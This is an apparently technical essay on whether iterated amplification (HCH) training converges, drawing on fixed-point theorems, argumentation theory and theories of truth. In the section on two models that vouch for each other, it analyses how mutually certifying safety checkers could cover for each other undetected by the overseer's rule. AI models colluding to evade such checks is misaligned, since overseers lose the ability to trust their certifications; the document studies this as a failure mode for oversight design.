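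Fitting also proved a stronger result that requires the level to fall only when the earlier replies are correct. Our induction still works with this weaker requirement, because by the time it relies on a reply, that reply is correct. This matters when H uses one reply to choose the next subquestion. To find the distance from x to y, for example, H might ask for the first step z and then for the distance from z to y. The second question is easier only if z is a step toward y.

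Ranks can also be infinite, for example when a question depends on infinitely many others. Seda and Hitzler's *Topology and Iterates in Computational Logic* shows that there is exactly one fixed point if every subquestion has a lower rank. Even so, repetition can converge to something other than that fixed point. One of the paper's examples, adapted here, involves an infinite row of offices. H can look up that a bridge is open. Office 0 reports a closure if a copy denies that the bridge is open, and every later office repeats the report of the office before it. The last question is whether any office reports a closure, which H answers by asking about all of them. In the only fixed point, the bridge is open and no office reports a closure.

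If the starting policy instead answers "no" to everything, office 0 reports a closure in round one, because the copy denied that the bridge was open. In round two office 0 withdraws the report, but office 1 repeats it, and it then moves along by one office per round. Each office eventually stops reporting the closure for good, but the answer to the last question stays at "yes" from round two onwards. So the sequence has a limit that is not a fixed point. No real overseer can ask infinitely many subquestions, and if H asks finitely many and all answers are definite, every question settles after finitely many rounds. But with a million offices, the wrong answer still lasts for a million rounds. Hitzler and Seda's book *Mathematical Aspects of Logic Programming Semantics* covers such generalised distances at length.

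### Copying, negating and deferring

Three small examples show what can happen without ranks. In the first, H asks a copy whether a bridge is safe and repeats the reply. In the second, H asks the same question but gives the opposite answer. The third has two questions, whether the bridge is safe and whether the city engineer would approve it, and H answers each by repeating a copy's reply to the other. Let p be the probability that the policy says the bridge is safe, and q the probability that it says the engineer would approve it.

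| H's rule | Fixed points with definite answers | All fixed points | Full updates | Partial updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | yes, no | every p | p never changes | p never changes |
| negate | none | p = 1/2 | p alternates with 1 − p | p approaches 1/2 |
| defer | both yes, both no | every pair with p = q | p and q swap every round | both approach the average of the starting p and q |

In a partial update, the new policy takes a share λ of its answers from the amplified system, with 0 < λ < 1, and the rest from the old policy. For the negated question, this changes p to (1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p), which multiplies the difference between p and 1/2 by 1 − 2λ. With λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.8, so p moves from 0.9 to 0.82, then to about 0.76, and after ten rounds to about 0.54. With full updates (λ = 1) the factor is −1, so p alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

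Partial updates may help explain why averaging over recent versions of the model seemed to make the 2018 training steadier. But mixing a policy with itself changes nothing, so partial updates leave the set of fixed points unchanged and cannot supply an answer that the rules leave undetermined. Under the negating rule, the policy ends up at 1/2 whether or not the bridge is safe, so we should not read 1/2 as an estimate of the risk.

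Cycles of length two are typical of negation. In *Fixed point theorems in logic programming*, Khamsi and Misane consider maps that reverse a partial order. Applying such a map twice preserves the order. Under suitable conditions, the twice-applied map has a lowest fixed point m and a highest fixed point M, and the original map sends each to the other. In the bridge example, m is "no" and M is "yes".

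Mathematicians who model genes as switches have studied larger systems of this kind. A Boolean network consists of finitely many yes-or-no components, each with a rule that sets its next value from the current values of others. F. Robert proved in 1980 that a network has one fixed point if these influences contain no loops. *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network* (Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas, 2020) states the result with a bound: a network with n components reaches the fixed point from every start within n rounds. Robert's result is the rank theorem for a finite list of yes-or-no questions.

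When questions refer to one another in loops, the existence and uniqueness of a fixed point can depend on whether each loop contains an even or odd number of reversals. A loop is positive if the number is even, as in copying and deferring, and negative if it is odd. According to *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks* (2013), a network without negative loops has at least one fixed point, and a network without positive loops has at most one. *Negative local feedbacks in Boolean networks* (2015) describes the simplest cases: a positive loop on its own has two fixed points, while a negative loop on its own has none and the network ends up in a cycle.

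Aracena and colleagues proved that if a network without positive loops has a fixed point, it reaches that point from every start within n rounds, just as a network without any loops does. We can therefore test whether a network without positive loops has a fixed point by running n + 1 rounds from any start and checking whether the last round changes anything.

Cycles can occur without negative loops. *Boolean automata isolated cycles and tangential double-cycles dynamics* (2022) notes that positive loops can also oscillate when all components update at once, as the two deferring questions do if they start with opposite answers. If we update one question at a time, their answers match after the first update. If the first question starts at "yes" and the second at "no", both end at "no" when the first updates first and at "yes" when the second does. The order of training then determines whether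 the policy's answer is that the bridge is safe.

Questions that don't depend on a loop can still have determined answers. Fitting put a copying rule with infinitely many solutions into the same program as a definition of the even numbers, and showed that the program still determines which numbers are even. The definition says that 0 is even and that any later number is even if the one before it is not. If the starting policy answers "yes" to everything, the answer to whether 1,000 is even changes in each of the first 1,000 rounds and then stays at "yes". Nobody watching the answers during those rounds could tell this from a cycle, but the ranks show in advance that the answer will stop changing.

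The path-finding task from the 2018 experiment contains a loop because one subquestion repeats the original. No ranking can satisfy the theorem's condition in that case, so the theorem doesn't explain the model's success. H sometimes considers random neighbours of the starting point, which probably helps because a better first step can then replace a worse one.

### Forcing the ranks to fall

An overseer can often remove a loop by rewriting the questions. Vaniver suggested in the HCH thread that Hugh could pass along the whole chain of questions that led to the current one, so that a copy would notice when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Fitting analyses a network-search program that does this. The program checks whether there is a path from x to y that avoids the points on a given list, and every subquestion adds a new point to the list. In a network of 64 points, at most 64 can be added.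 Including the history in each chess position similarly rules out endless play, because the game ends after a threefold repetition.

This requires a larger set of questions. There are 2⁶⁴ sets of points that the list could contain, or more than ten billion billion, and the policy has to train on these subquestions too. Good generalisation might make up for the size of this set, but training on every question could then no longer be the reason distillation is exact.

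Vaniver's other suggestion was to pass along a number showing how far Hugh has subdivided the question. H can turn this into a depth budget, where each subquestion carries a smaller number than its parent question and H answers unaided when the number reaches 0. Every question then has a rank and F has a single fixed point, even for the bridge examples. With a budget of any size, the copying rule returns H's unaided opinion. The negating rule reverses that opinion once per level, so the answer alternates between "yes" and "no" as the budget increases by 1. The policy no longer cycles over the rounds, but its answer depends on the arbitrary choice of budget. An overseer can increase the budget as a test, because an answer that keeps changing probably depends on a loop or on a decomposition that is still incomplete.

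It is unclear how much people could accomplish with modest limits on depth, time and questions. cousin_it asked about a tree of ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions of the next level. That adds up to about 1.1 billion working days, or some three million years. paulfchristiano guessed that such a tree could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass around pointers to longer texts, but added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it doubted it, arguing that nobody can become fluent in calculus in one day.

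### What could HCH compute?

Kennaway worried that smaller questions would bring only speed, since unaided Hugh would eventually reach the same answers. But the speedup could be enormous. In 2020 Hubinger studied which problems HCH could solve if H were an algorithm whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the question's length. H can consult the model freely. A training method "accesses" a class of yes-or-no problems if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which any model that perfectly imitates the amplified system always answers correctly.

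In weak HCH, people and copies exchange ordinary text, and H has time to read only short texts. In strong HCH, the text may contain pointers to other texts of any length. Neither version limits the depth of the tree. Hubinger first showed that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Hubinger then showed in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* that it also accesses EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Strong HCH accesses R, the problems that some program always decides in finite time. These results are lower bounds, so both versions might be able to solve problems outside these classes.

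The strategy for EXP lets H follow a long computation while seeing little of it. Suppose a simple machine has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes one square of a tape at a time, and H wants to know its state after step N. To answer a question about step i, H asks copies for the machine's state, the current symbol and the symbols on the two neighbouring squares after step i − 1. H then applies the machine's rule once. Questions about other squares also reduce to questions about the previous step, and H knows the answers at step 0. N may be exponentially large, but H only has to write it down, and 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits.

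The step number serves as a rank here, so HCH is unique for these questions. But our theorem guarantees the final answer only after N + 1 rounds, which for N = 2¹⁰⁰ is more than 10³⁰. Hubinger avoids these rounds by assuming a perfect model, but no polynomial-time model can meet that assumption, because some problems in EXP provably need more than polynomial time. The results therefore describe the end point, and we can infer little from them about what a feasible number of rounds could achieve.

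Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, obtained related results, including the effect of depth, for language models that call themselves on subtasks, with each call seeing only its own context. If the context may grow polynomially with the input, a model that makes no such calls can solve only problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. A constant depth of nested calls extends this to PSPACE and unlimited depth to EXP, provided that the model may run for long enough. Yang and colleagues also proved that no other way of organising the calls can solve more problems within the same limits. Capping the depth at a constant therefore reduces what the model can solve if PSPACE is smaller than EXP, as complexity theorists believe. Solving every problem in EXP may require exponentially deep nesting.

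### Do real questions have ranks?

Some practical tasks come with a natural rank. Yang and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. The rank is the number of free variables, which falls with every call because each call fixes one more variable. This guarantees that the search can end, but the model still has to get each step right. After training on easy and medium puzzles, it scored 98 per cent on easy ones, 95 per cent on medium ones and 64 per cent on harder ones, where guessing would give 50.

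Long documents also have a rank, which is their length. In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a text into equal parts until each is short enough for the language model, then combines the answers by fixed rules. They proved that it always stops, and the number of calls is known in advance. Ordinary recursive language models lack this guarantee because the model writes the code that decides when to split and when to stop. The fixed scheme did better in 29 of 36 comparisons. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) also notes that a recursive model that handled a million tokens well had no stopping rule derived from the structure of its task.

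Splitting by length does not ensure that the parts contain what H needs. In Roy and colleagues' worst case, every part must be right, so 99 per cent accuracy on each of 32 parts guarantees only about 72 per cent overall, even if the parts are combined without error. When a single part determines the answer, accuracy stays at 99 per cent for any length.

Open-ended questions are harder to rank. Christiano and colleagues argue that people can usefully divide a question such as which of two public transit designs is better. H can ask about usefulness, costs and risks, and divide each of these again. The division need not be efficient, since any improvement over a single copy gives a useful training signal, and human organisations often outdo individuals. This argument makes it plausible that decomposition helps, but does not show that it ends. For example, the number of passengers depends on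 the fares, the fares depend on the costs, and the costs depend on the number of passengers.

Fitting advises programmers to know what gets simpler with each call while they write the program, since finding a suitable measure afterwards may be very hard. For amplification, this would mean deciding before training starts which subquestions H may ask. For the transit system, H might fix a provisional fare and ask for passenger numbers at that fare, which breaks the loop but requires a guess. Vaniver mentioned an alternative that avoids guessing, in which a copy that cannot make progress can report that it doesn't know.

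## What can an ordering of answers settle when questions refer back to each other?

If a copy may reply "I don't know", a policy can leave a looping question open instead of guessing. We again write "?" for no answer and place X below Y if Y keeps all of X's definite answers. The silent policy, written ⊥, is at the bottom of this order and answers "?" to everything, like X₀ in the permutation task. A process that starts at ⊥ and only adds answers has a limit even when the questions form loops, and the proof doesn't use distances.

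### Growing from silence

The theorem, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, concerns increasing sequences of policies, in which each policy lies above the one before. Such a sequence has a least upper bound, the policy that gives an answer whenever some policy in the sequence gives it. Suppose F is monotone, meaning that F(X) is below F(Y) whenever X is below Y. Suppose F is also continuous, meaning that it takes the least upper bound of any increasing sequence to the least upper bound of the policies it produces from that sequence. Then the sequence ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), ... increases, and its least upper bound L is the least fixed point of F. *Kleene's fixed point theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab, states this for any partial order with a least element in which increasing sequences have least upper bounds.

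The proof begins with ⊥, which is below everything and therefore below F(⊥). Applying F to both sides repeatedly shows that the sequence increases. By continuity, F(L) is the least upper bound of F(⊥), F(F(⊥)) and so on, which is L, so L is a fixed point. If Y is another fixed point, then ⊥ is below Y, so Fⁿ(⊥) is below Fⁿ(Y) = Y for every n, and therefore L is below Y.

For the overseer, monotonicity means that more help never reverses or withdraws an answer. An H who reads replies one at a time, and answers "?" on meeting a "?", satisfies this automatically. If H reaches a definite answer with copies of X, every reply it read was definite, so copies of any policy above X give the same replies and H gives the same answer. H can also be monotone without stopping at every "?". When the question is whether any of three inspectors found a crack, H can answer "yes" as soon as one copy reports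 a crack, even if the others reply "?". But H may not treat a "?" as a "no", because a later reply could report a crack.

Continuity holds if each of H's answers depends on finitely many subanswers. If L supplies all of them, some finite round already has, so H answers in the next round. A human overseer meets this condition automatically. The first condition is harder to meet. Even the program that played H in the 2018 path-finding task violates it, because it replaces a poor first step with a better one. An order that ranks answers by quality would suit that task better.

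Computer scientists use the theorem to define what a program with a loop computes. One example, from a University of Cambridge lecture, is a loop that multiplies y by x and lowers x by 1 until x reaches 0. The construction starts from a program that never returns anything. One round gives the result for x = 0, the next adds the result for x = 1, and the least fixed point returns x! · y for every positive x. Ranks would work here too, but the theorem also covers a loop that never ends, for which the least fixed point returns nothing.

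The copying, negating and deferring rules all stay at "?" because H waits for a reply that never comes. The circle of transit questions about passengers, fares and costs also stays at "?", unless H can find one of the three figures some other way.

With a random overseer H, a question may be answered only some of the time. Suppose H answers a question unaided 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise puts the same question to two copies and answers only if both reply. If each copy replies with probability p, H replies with probability 0.4 + 0.6p². Starting from a policy that never answers, this probability rises to 0.4, 0.496, 0.548 and 0.580, and approaches 2/3, which is the probability that the tree of consultations ever ends. But p = 1 also solves the equation, so a policy that always answers would continue to do so, although a third of the consultations behind its answers would never finish.

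Here H asks 1.2 subquestions on average, more than the limit of 1 that the contraction bound requires. If H instead answers unaided 60 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.8 and the equation becomes p = 0.6 + 0.4p². Its only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 1. So in this family of overseers, a second fixed point appears exactly when the contraction argument fails.

### Two models that vouch for each other

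The ordering of partly silent policies has a bottom but no top, since no policy lies above both one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no" to the same question. For some purposes we can describe a policy more simply, as the set of claims it accepts. We then order policies by inclusion, from the empty set up to the set of all claims. Any collection of these sets has a union and an intersection, which makes the order a complete lattice.

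Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved in 1927 that every monotone map on such sets has a fixed point. In *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955), Tarski extended the result to all complete lattices and showed that the fixed points form a complete lattice, so there is always a least and a greatest fixed point. The map does not have to be continuous.

To find the greatest fixed point, call a set S self-supporting if every claim in S is also in F(S), and let U be the union of all self-supporting sets. Each self-supporting S lies inside U, so F(S) lies inside F(U) by monotonicity, and therefore S does too. Their union U then also lies inside F(U), so U is self-supporting. Applying F to both sides shows that F(U) is self-supporting as well, so F(U) lies inside U and the two are equal. Every fixed point is self-supporting and so lies inside U, which makes U the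 greatest. Reversing the inclusions and taking an intersection instead of a union gives the least fixed point.

Without completeness, a monotone map may have no fixed point. Suppose that infinitely many claims are arranged in a fixed order, that a list of accepted claims must be finite, and that each round adds the first claim not yet on the list. This map is monotone, but no finite list is a fixed point. Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, proved that every lattice that is not complete has a monotone map with no fixed point.

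Suppose developers want to use two models, A and B, as safety checkers. In each round, H certifies A only if the current policy certifies B, and certifies B only if the current policy certifies A.

| Certificates at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither |
| A only | B only | A only |
| B only | A only | B only |
| both | both | both |

The least fixed point certifies neither model, because every certificate in it must trace back in finitely many steps to something H established without relying on other certificates. The greatest certifies both, because a certificate stays in place until there is a reason to remove it. A cautious overseer would choose the least, but then the two models never receive certificates even if both are sound. The greatest would certify them, but it would also certify two models that are covering for each other.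 The rule is the same in both cases, so H cannot use it to determine whether the models are sound or covering for each other.

Evidence from outside the loop can settle which models to certify. Suppose a human audits A, and H then certifies A if it passed and refuses if it failed, whatever the policy's answer about B. The only fixed point then certifies both models if A passed and neither if it failed. In a ring of 100 models, where each depends on the one before, a single audit would settle all 100 within 100 rounds, but an error in that audit would also spread to all of them.

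*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) builds a theory of argument on the cautious choice. It starts with a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. A set S defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of S. Let D(S) be the set of arguments that S defends. Adding arguments to S never removes any from D(S), so D is monotone, and Dung calls its least fixed point the grounded extension.

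In Dung's example, A and B, whose countries are at war, dispute who is blocking negotiations. A complains that B's government does not recognise A's. B replies that A's government does not recognise B's either, and A answers that B's is a terrorist government. The complaint and the reply attack each other, and A's answer attacks the reply. The iteration starts from the empty set. Round one accepts A's answer, because nothing attacks it. Round two also accepts the complaint, because its only attacker is the reply, which an accepted argument now attacks. No round accepts the reply.

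The outcome is different when two arguments attack only each other. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and presumably was one because he was a Quaker. Here the grounded extension is empty. Each argument defends itself, so D leaves all four possible sets unchanged. The greatest fixed point contains both arguments, which makes it incoherent, whereas the two certificates could both be justified. Dung therefore considers only sets without internal attacks, which leaves the empty set and the two sets with one argument each.

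Dung's theory also includes a result similar to the rank theorem. If there is no endless chain of arguments in which each attacks the previous one, then exactly one set of arguments contains no internal attacks and equals the set of arguments it defends.

### Starting from random answers

A neural network starts with random answers rather than with every question unanswered, so Kleene's theorem does not guarantee that it will reach the least fixed point.

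Monotonicity still gives a partial guarantee. Since ⊥ lies below every policy X, Fⁿ(⊥) lies below Fⁿ(X). So with exact distillation, after n rounds a network has every answer that n rounds from silence would have produced, whatever policy it started from. Every question that the least fixed point L answers therefore settles on L's answer from any start. Sets of accepted claims also have an upper bound, because any claim the process keeps would also be kept if it started from the set of all claims.

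The starting answers affect only the answers to questions that L leaves open. If a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of the two models starts with a certificate, the process stays at "neither" with probability 1/4, stays at "both" with probability 1/4, and alternates with probability 1/2.

Developers could try to imitate the theorem by first training a model to answer "I don't know" to everything. But distillation would then have to copy "I don't know" as faithfully as it copies definite answers, and a network that generalises well from the questions it has seen tends to guess on the others. Suppose each round of distillation has a 1 per cent chance of turning a "?" on a copying question into a definite answer. After 100 rounds, about 63 per cent of such questions have a definite answer, which the copying rule preserves. A contraction shrinks old errors while new ones arrive, but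 the order has no comparable effect, so a single error on a loop can last indefinitely.

There is no general rate of convergence either. With a finite list of n questions, starting from silence, every round adds at least one answer until the process stops, so n rounds are enough. With infinitely many questions, there may be no way to tell how long to wait. For instance, H can follow a computer program by reading off the output if the program has stopped, and otherwise asking a copy about the program's next state. The least fixed point includes an answer to the question if and only if the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. A question still open after a million rounds may be part of a loop, or it may be answered in the next round.

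Without continuity, even an endless sequence of rounds may not be enough, as with the infinite row of offices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) gives a similar example, an infinite list of sentences in which the first is trivially true and each later one says that the one before it is true. An extra sentence says that the whole list is true, and starting from silence, it is still unanswered after any finite number of rounds.

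Logicians continue past the finite rounds by combining all their answers into a stage called ω and applying F again. Stage ω + 1 then answers the extra sentence. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2006), in *Ultimate approximation and its application in nonmonotonic knowledge representation systems*, restate a 1976 theorem that in an order with a bottom, where every chain has a least upper bound, a monotone map reaches its least fixed point if we continue through enough of these transfinite stages. nLab's *fixed point* gives a proof by Dito Pataraia that doesn't use the stages. Both results establish that the least fixed point exists, but a training run has only finitely many rounds, so it never reaches stage ω.

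### When silence counts as evidence

Overseers often treat the absence of a warning as a good sign. Suppose H approves a new model unless a copy of X reports a defect. An early policy reports no defect, so H approves. A later policy reports one, so H withdraws the approval. The later policy is above the earlier one in the ordering, but H's answer has changed, so the round is not monotone.

Even with "?" allowed, there may then be no fixed point. Suppose H asks a copy whether the bridge is safe, answers "no" if the copy says "yes", and answers "yes" otherwise. Starting from the silent policy, H answers "yes", then "no", then "yes" again, so none of the three answers is stable. The philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap raised the same problem for theories of truth that allow sentences to be neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those theories fail if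 the language contains a "not" that turns "neither" into "true".

Like the maps that Khamsi and Misane consider, some of these overseers reverse the order on sets of claims. Tarski's theorem then applies to pairs of rounds. In Dung's setting, let N(S) be the set of arguments that no member of S attacks. Adding arguments to S can only remove arguments from N(S). An argument is in N(N(S)) if N(S) contains none of its attackers, which means that S attacks all of them, so N(N(S)) = D(S).

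The least fixed point m of the double round is therefore the grounded extension. Let M be the greatest fixed point. With finitely many arguments, whatever the starting set, the process eventually accepts every argument in m permanently and rejects every argument outside M permanently. If it starts from m, it alternates forever between accepting and rejecting the arguments that are in M but not in m. In the dispute about negotiations, m and M coincide, so the status of every argument settles. In the Nixon example, m is empty and M contains both arguments. A process that starts from the empty set alternates between accepting both arguments and accepting neither, but one that starts from a single argument continues to accept only that argument.

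If three arguments attack one another in a ring, a single application of N changes every set of them. Dung illustrates this with three people in a ring, each in love with the next. No lasting match among them is possible, and Dung sees this as a fact about the situation rather than a fault in the reasoning.

Many rules require some claims to be present and others to be absent. Van Gelder's alternating fixed point, a standard construction in logic programming, handles these two conditions separately. It starts with a guess about which claims hold and uses that guess only to judge which claims are absent. The rules that the guess doesn't block then build up from no claims to their least fixed point, which becomes the next guess. A larger guess blocks more rules, so each step reverses the order of guesses and two steps preserve it.

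For example, we can take the two models that vouch for each other and add a rule that H hires a human checker unless A has a certificate. The alternating construction gives neither model a certificate, because neither has support from outside the loop, so H hires the checker. But the ordinary rounds also have a fixed point in which both models hold certificates and H hires nobody. A trained policy that starts at that fixed point stays there, even though the alternating construction gives a different result.

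To predict what ordinary rounds will do from an unknown start, we can track two sets: the claims that H certainly accepts and the claims that H possibly accepts. This is the main idea of approximation fixpoint theory, which Denecker and colleagues developed to treat several logics of incomplete information together. Consider four claims about an evaluation:

- The log is complete. H checks this by hand and accepts it.
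- Someone may have altered the results. H accepts this unless the policy accepts that the log is complete.
- The results are reliable. H accepts this if the policy accepts that the log is complete and does not accept that someone may have altered the results.
- The file needs another review. H accepts this unless the policy already accepts it.

| Round | Certainly accepted | Possibly accepted |
|---|---|---|
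| 0 | none | all four |
| 1 | log | all four |
| 2 | log | log, reliability, review |
| 3 | log, reliability | log, reliability, review |
| 4 | log, reliability | log, reliability, review |

The overseer's rule neither preserves nor reverses the order of the accepted sets, but the pair of sets becomes more precise with every change. The process on pairs is therefore monotone and has a least fixed point. Denecker and colleagues prove that this fixed point brackets every fixed point of the original map. With exact distillation, a policy that starts from any set of claims also lies between the two columns after the same number of rounds. From round three onwards, only the claim about another review still changes, and it changes every round.

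There is usually more than one way to update the two sets, and some ways give wider brackets than others. Denecker and colleagues proved that every map on a complete lattice has a single most precise update. This update accepts a claim as certain if H would accept it under every set of claims that is still possible. But with 20 claims in doubt, that may mean checking more than a million sets.

### The same choice in theories of truth

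Philosophers have studied rounds of this kind for decades, with sentences about truth in place of subquestions. The liar sentence ("This sentence is not true") corresponds to the negating question, and the truth-teller ("This sentence is true") corresponds to the copying question. Tarski avoided both by giving each use of "true" a level in advance and letting it apply only to sentences of lower levels, which is the rank condition.

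Kripke (1975) objected in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* that speakers often cannot know the levels. He imagines that John Dean, formerly Nixon's White House counsel, asserts that everything Nixon has said about Watergate is false, while Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each statement covers the other, so no assignment of levels allows both. The facts can still settle both statements. Suppose Dean has also truthfully said that a burglary took place, and everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is false. Round one settles these ordinary statements. Round two makes Nixon's sweeping statement false, because Dean has said something true, and round three makes Dean's sweeping statement true, because everything Nixon has said is now false.

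Kripke starts with "true" undefined for every sentence and extends it by monotone steps to the least fixed point, through transfinite stages if necessary. A sentence's level is the stage at which it first receives a value, so nobody has to assign it. If Dean and Nixon had said nothing else about Watergate, their two statements would have stayed undefined. The wording would be the same either way, so inspecting it cannot filter out the troublesome sentences. An overseer faces a similar difficulty in deciding which subquestions are safe to ask.

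The same steps can reach other fixed points from different starting points. If we start with the truth-teller either true or false, it keeps that value in the fixed point we reach. The liar has no value in any fixed point. Kripke also singles out the largest fixed point whose values no other fixed point contradicts, which assigns as many values as possible without arbitrary choices. Fitting notes that it leaves the truth-teller undefined too. Kripke thought the least fixed point was probably the most natural model of truth but made no firm recommendation.

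Gupta and Belnap objected that such a theory leaves a choice open even when all the facts are fixed, since the truth-teller can be true, false or neither. Their revision theory permits only "true" and "not true". It starts from any assignment of these values and repeatedly recalculates every sentence's value from the previous assignment, much as a network that starts with random answers would update them each round. A sentence is stable if its value never changes after some stage, and categorical if it settles on the same value from every start. These definitions compare values only for equality, so they need neither a metric nor an order on answers.

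The liar alternates forever, which Gupta and Belnap regard as a correct description of its behavior. The truth-teller keeps whatever value it starts with, so it is stable but not categorical. Their full theory continues the revisions through transfinite stages. At stage ω, every sentence that has settled keeps its value, and any other sentence may take either truth value.

In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeated revision settles three sentences that start with definite truth values, but Kripke's usual rules leave them undefined if they start that way. Sentence 1 states that sentence 2 or sentence 3 is true, sentence 2 that sentence 1 is true, and sentence 3 that sentence 1 is not true. From any definite start, exactly one of sentences 2 and 3 is true after one revision, so sentence 1 is true after two. After three revisions, sentences 1 and 2 are true, sentence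 3 is not, and nothing changes again. If all three start undefined, they stay undefined because none can get a value until another has one.

The bracket of certain and possible claims makes no progress on this example either, because it records the possible truth values of each sentence separately and loses the fact that exactly one of the two sentences is true. *Approximation Fixpoint Theory with Refined Approximation Spaces* (2025) extends the theory to approximations finer than such brackets. In *Revision without revision sequences*, Rivello looks for a middle way between the two theories of truth, using a monotone map that builds sets of stable truths from below.

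Aladdin Yaqūb, who also works with revision sequences, drew a different lesson from the truth-teller. Yaqūb argued that if some sentences refer to truth in a way that cannot be eliminated, the facts alone do not determine which sentences are true, and we have to posit an initial set of truths before the revisions can begin.

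## If every round is an improvement, must the process settle?

Developers who repeat a training loop usually watch a score, such as the share of test questions the model gets right, and continue while it rises. Unlike the partial orders on answers, a score ranks any two policies. Suppose the score V(X) of a policy X never exceeds 1 and no round lowers it. Then the scores V(X), V(F(X)), V(F(F(X))), ... converge to their least upper bound v. Some round comes within any chosen margin of v, and every later round stays within that margin because scores never fall.

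The policies themselves may not converge. Suppose V is accuracy on a fixed list of 500 test questions. After V levels off, the answers to all other questions can still cycle or drift. For example, if no test question asks about a particular bridge, successive policies may alternate between calling it safe and unsafe without any change in score.

A process can strictly improve in every round and still never settle. Suppose a policy recommends one of two transit designs and supports its choice with a report. Each round switches the recommendation and halves the gap between the report's score and 1. If the first score is 1/2, the next are 3/4, 7/8 and so on, but the recommendation keeps switching forever.

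The scores can also converge to a value that another round would improve. Suppose a policy is described only by its accuracy x, and a round moves x halfway to 0.5 if x is below 0.5, and halfway to 1 otherwise. Starting from 0, the accuracies are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, approaching 0.5 but never reaching it. If a policy did start at exactly 0.5, the next round would raise its accuracy to 0.75, and later rounds would bring it closer to 1.

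### From scores to policies

If there are finitely many policies and every round raises the score unless the policy is already a fixed point, the process must settle. It cannot return to a policy it has left, so with N policies it reaches a fixed point within N − 1 rounds. This covers any real language model in principle, since its parameters have limited precision. But three billion parameters of 16 bits each have 2 to the power of 48 billion possible settings, so the bound is useless in practice.

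For infinitely many policies, the standard result is a theorem that Willard Zangwill published in 1969. Let M(X) be the set of all policies that a round might produce from X, which allows for chance in training. We also choose a solution set Γ, for example the policies that no round can improve. *Full Convergence of the Iterative Bayesian Update* (2019) states the theorem with these conditions:

- The whole sequence stays inside a compact set of policies.
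- M is closed outside Γ. This means that if policies Xₙ approach X, and policies Yₙ from the sets M(Xₙ) approach Y, then Y belongs to M(X).
- The score is continuous. It rises strictly in every round that starts outside Γ, and never falls in a round that starts inside.

Every limit point of the sequence then lies in Γ. A limit point is a policy that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

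The proof starts with a limit point X and a subsequence of policies that converges to it. By compactness, we can choose the subsequence so that the policies' successors also converge to some policy Y. The scores converge to a single value and V is continuous, so V(X) = V(Y). If X were outside Γ, where M is closed, then Y would belong to M(X) and V(Y) would be greater than V(X). This contradicts the equality, so X is in Γ.

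The process that stalls at 0.5 violates the second condition, because a round takes policies just below 0.5 to policies just below 0.5 but takes 0.5 itself to 0.75. The transit example satisfies the conditions once we add the two policies with perfect reports, each of which a round turns into the other. Both belong to Γ and are limit points, so the theorem holds even though the recommendation never settles. If Γ contains only one policy, the sequence must converge to it.

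*Fixed-point and coordinate descent algorithms for regularized kernel methods* (2010) presents Zangwill's theorem alongside Banach's. Zangwill's theorem doesn't require distances to shrink, but it only locates the limit points and gives no convergence rate.

### Collect now or wait?

Dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions taken one step at a time, uses both routes. According to Bertsekas's *Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2022), the theory depends almost entirely on whether the underlying map is monotone and whether it is a contraction. Contractive models mostly come from discounted problems, in which a cost tomorrow counts for a little less than the same cost today. They have one solution, and repeating the map leads to it from any starting point. Models that are only monotone may have several solutions, and repetition may succeed from some starting points and fail from others.

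In an example adapted from Bertsekas, a machine can either collect a prize of 1 or wait a day without penalty. Let J be the estimated value of this situation. Each round replaces J with the larger of 1, the value of collecting, and J, the estimated value of waiting. Estimates below 1 rise to 1, the correct value, but every estimate above 1 is a fixed point. An estimate of 50 stays at 50 because waiting a day leads back to the same situation, which is also estimated to be worth 50.

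If a day's delay multiplies the value by 0.9, each round instead replaces J with the larger of 1 and 0.9J. An estimate of 50 then falls to 45, then 40.5, and reaches 1 after 38 rounds. The map is now a contraction with factor 0.9, and 1 is its only fixed point.

Policy iteration improves a decision rule directly. It calculates the current rule's value, then switches to another action if taking that action once and then following the old rule is at least as good. Suppose there is no discount and the current rule is to collect a reward of 1 at once. Waiting one day and then collecting is also worth 1, so the procedure may switch to waiting. But the new rule waits every day, so it never collects and is worth nothing. The next round switches back, and the procedure can alternate forever. An overseer who checks one step of a plan and relies on copies of the old policy for the rest could make the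 same mistake.

Switching only when the new action is strictly better would prevent this cycle, but in other problems it can leave the process stuck on a rule that isn't the best. Suppose leaving carries a fee of 1 instead of a prize, while waiting is still free. The best rule is now to wait forever. If the current rule is to leave at once, waiting one day and then leaving costs the same, so there is no strict improvement and the rule never changes.

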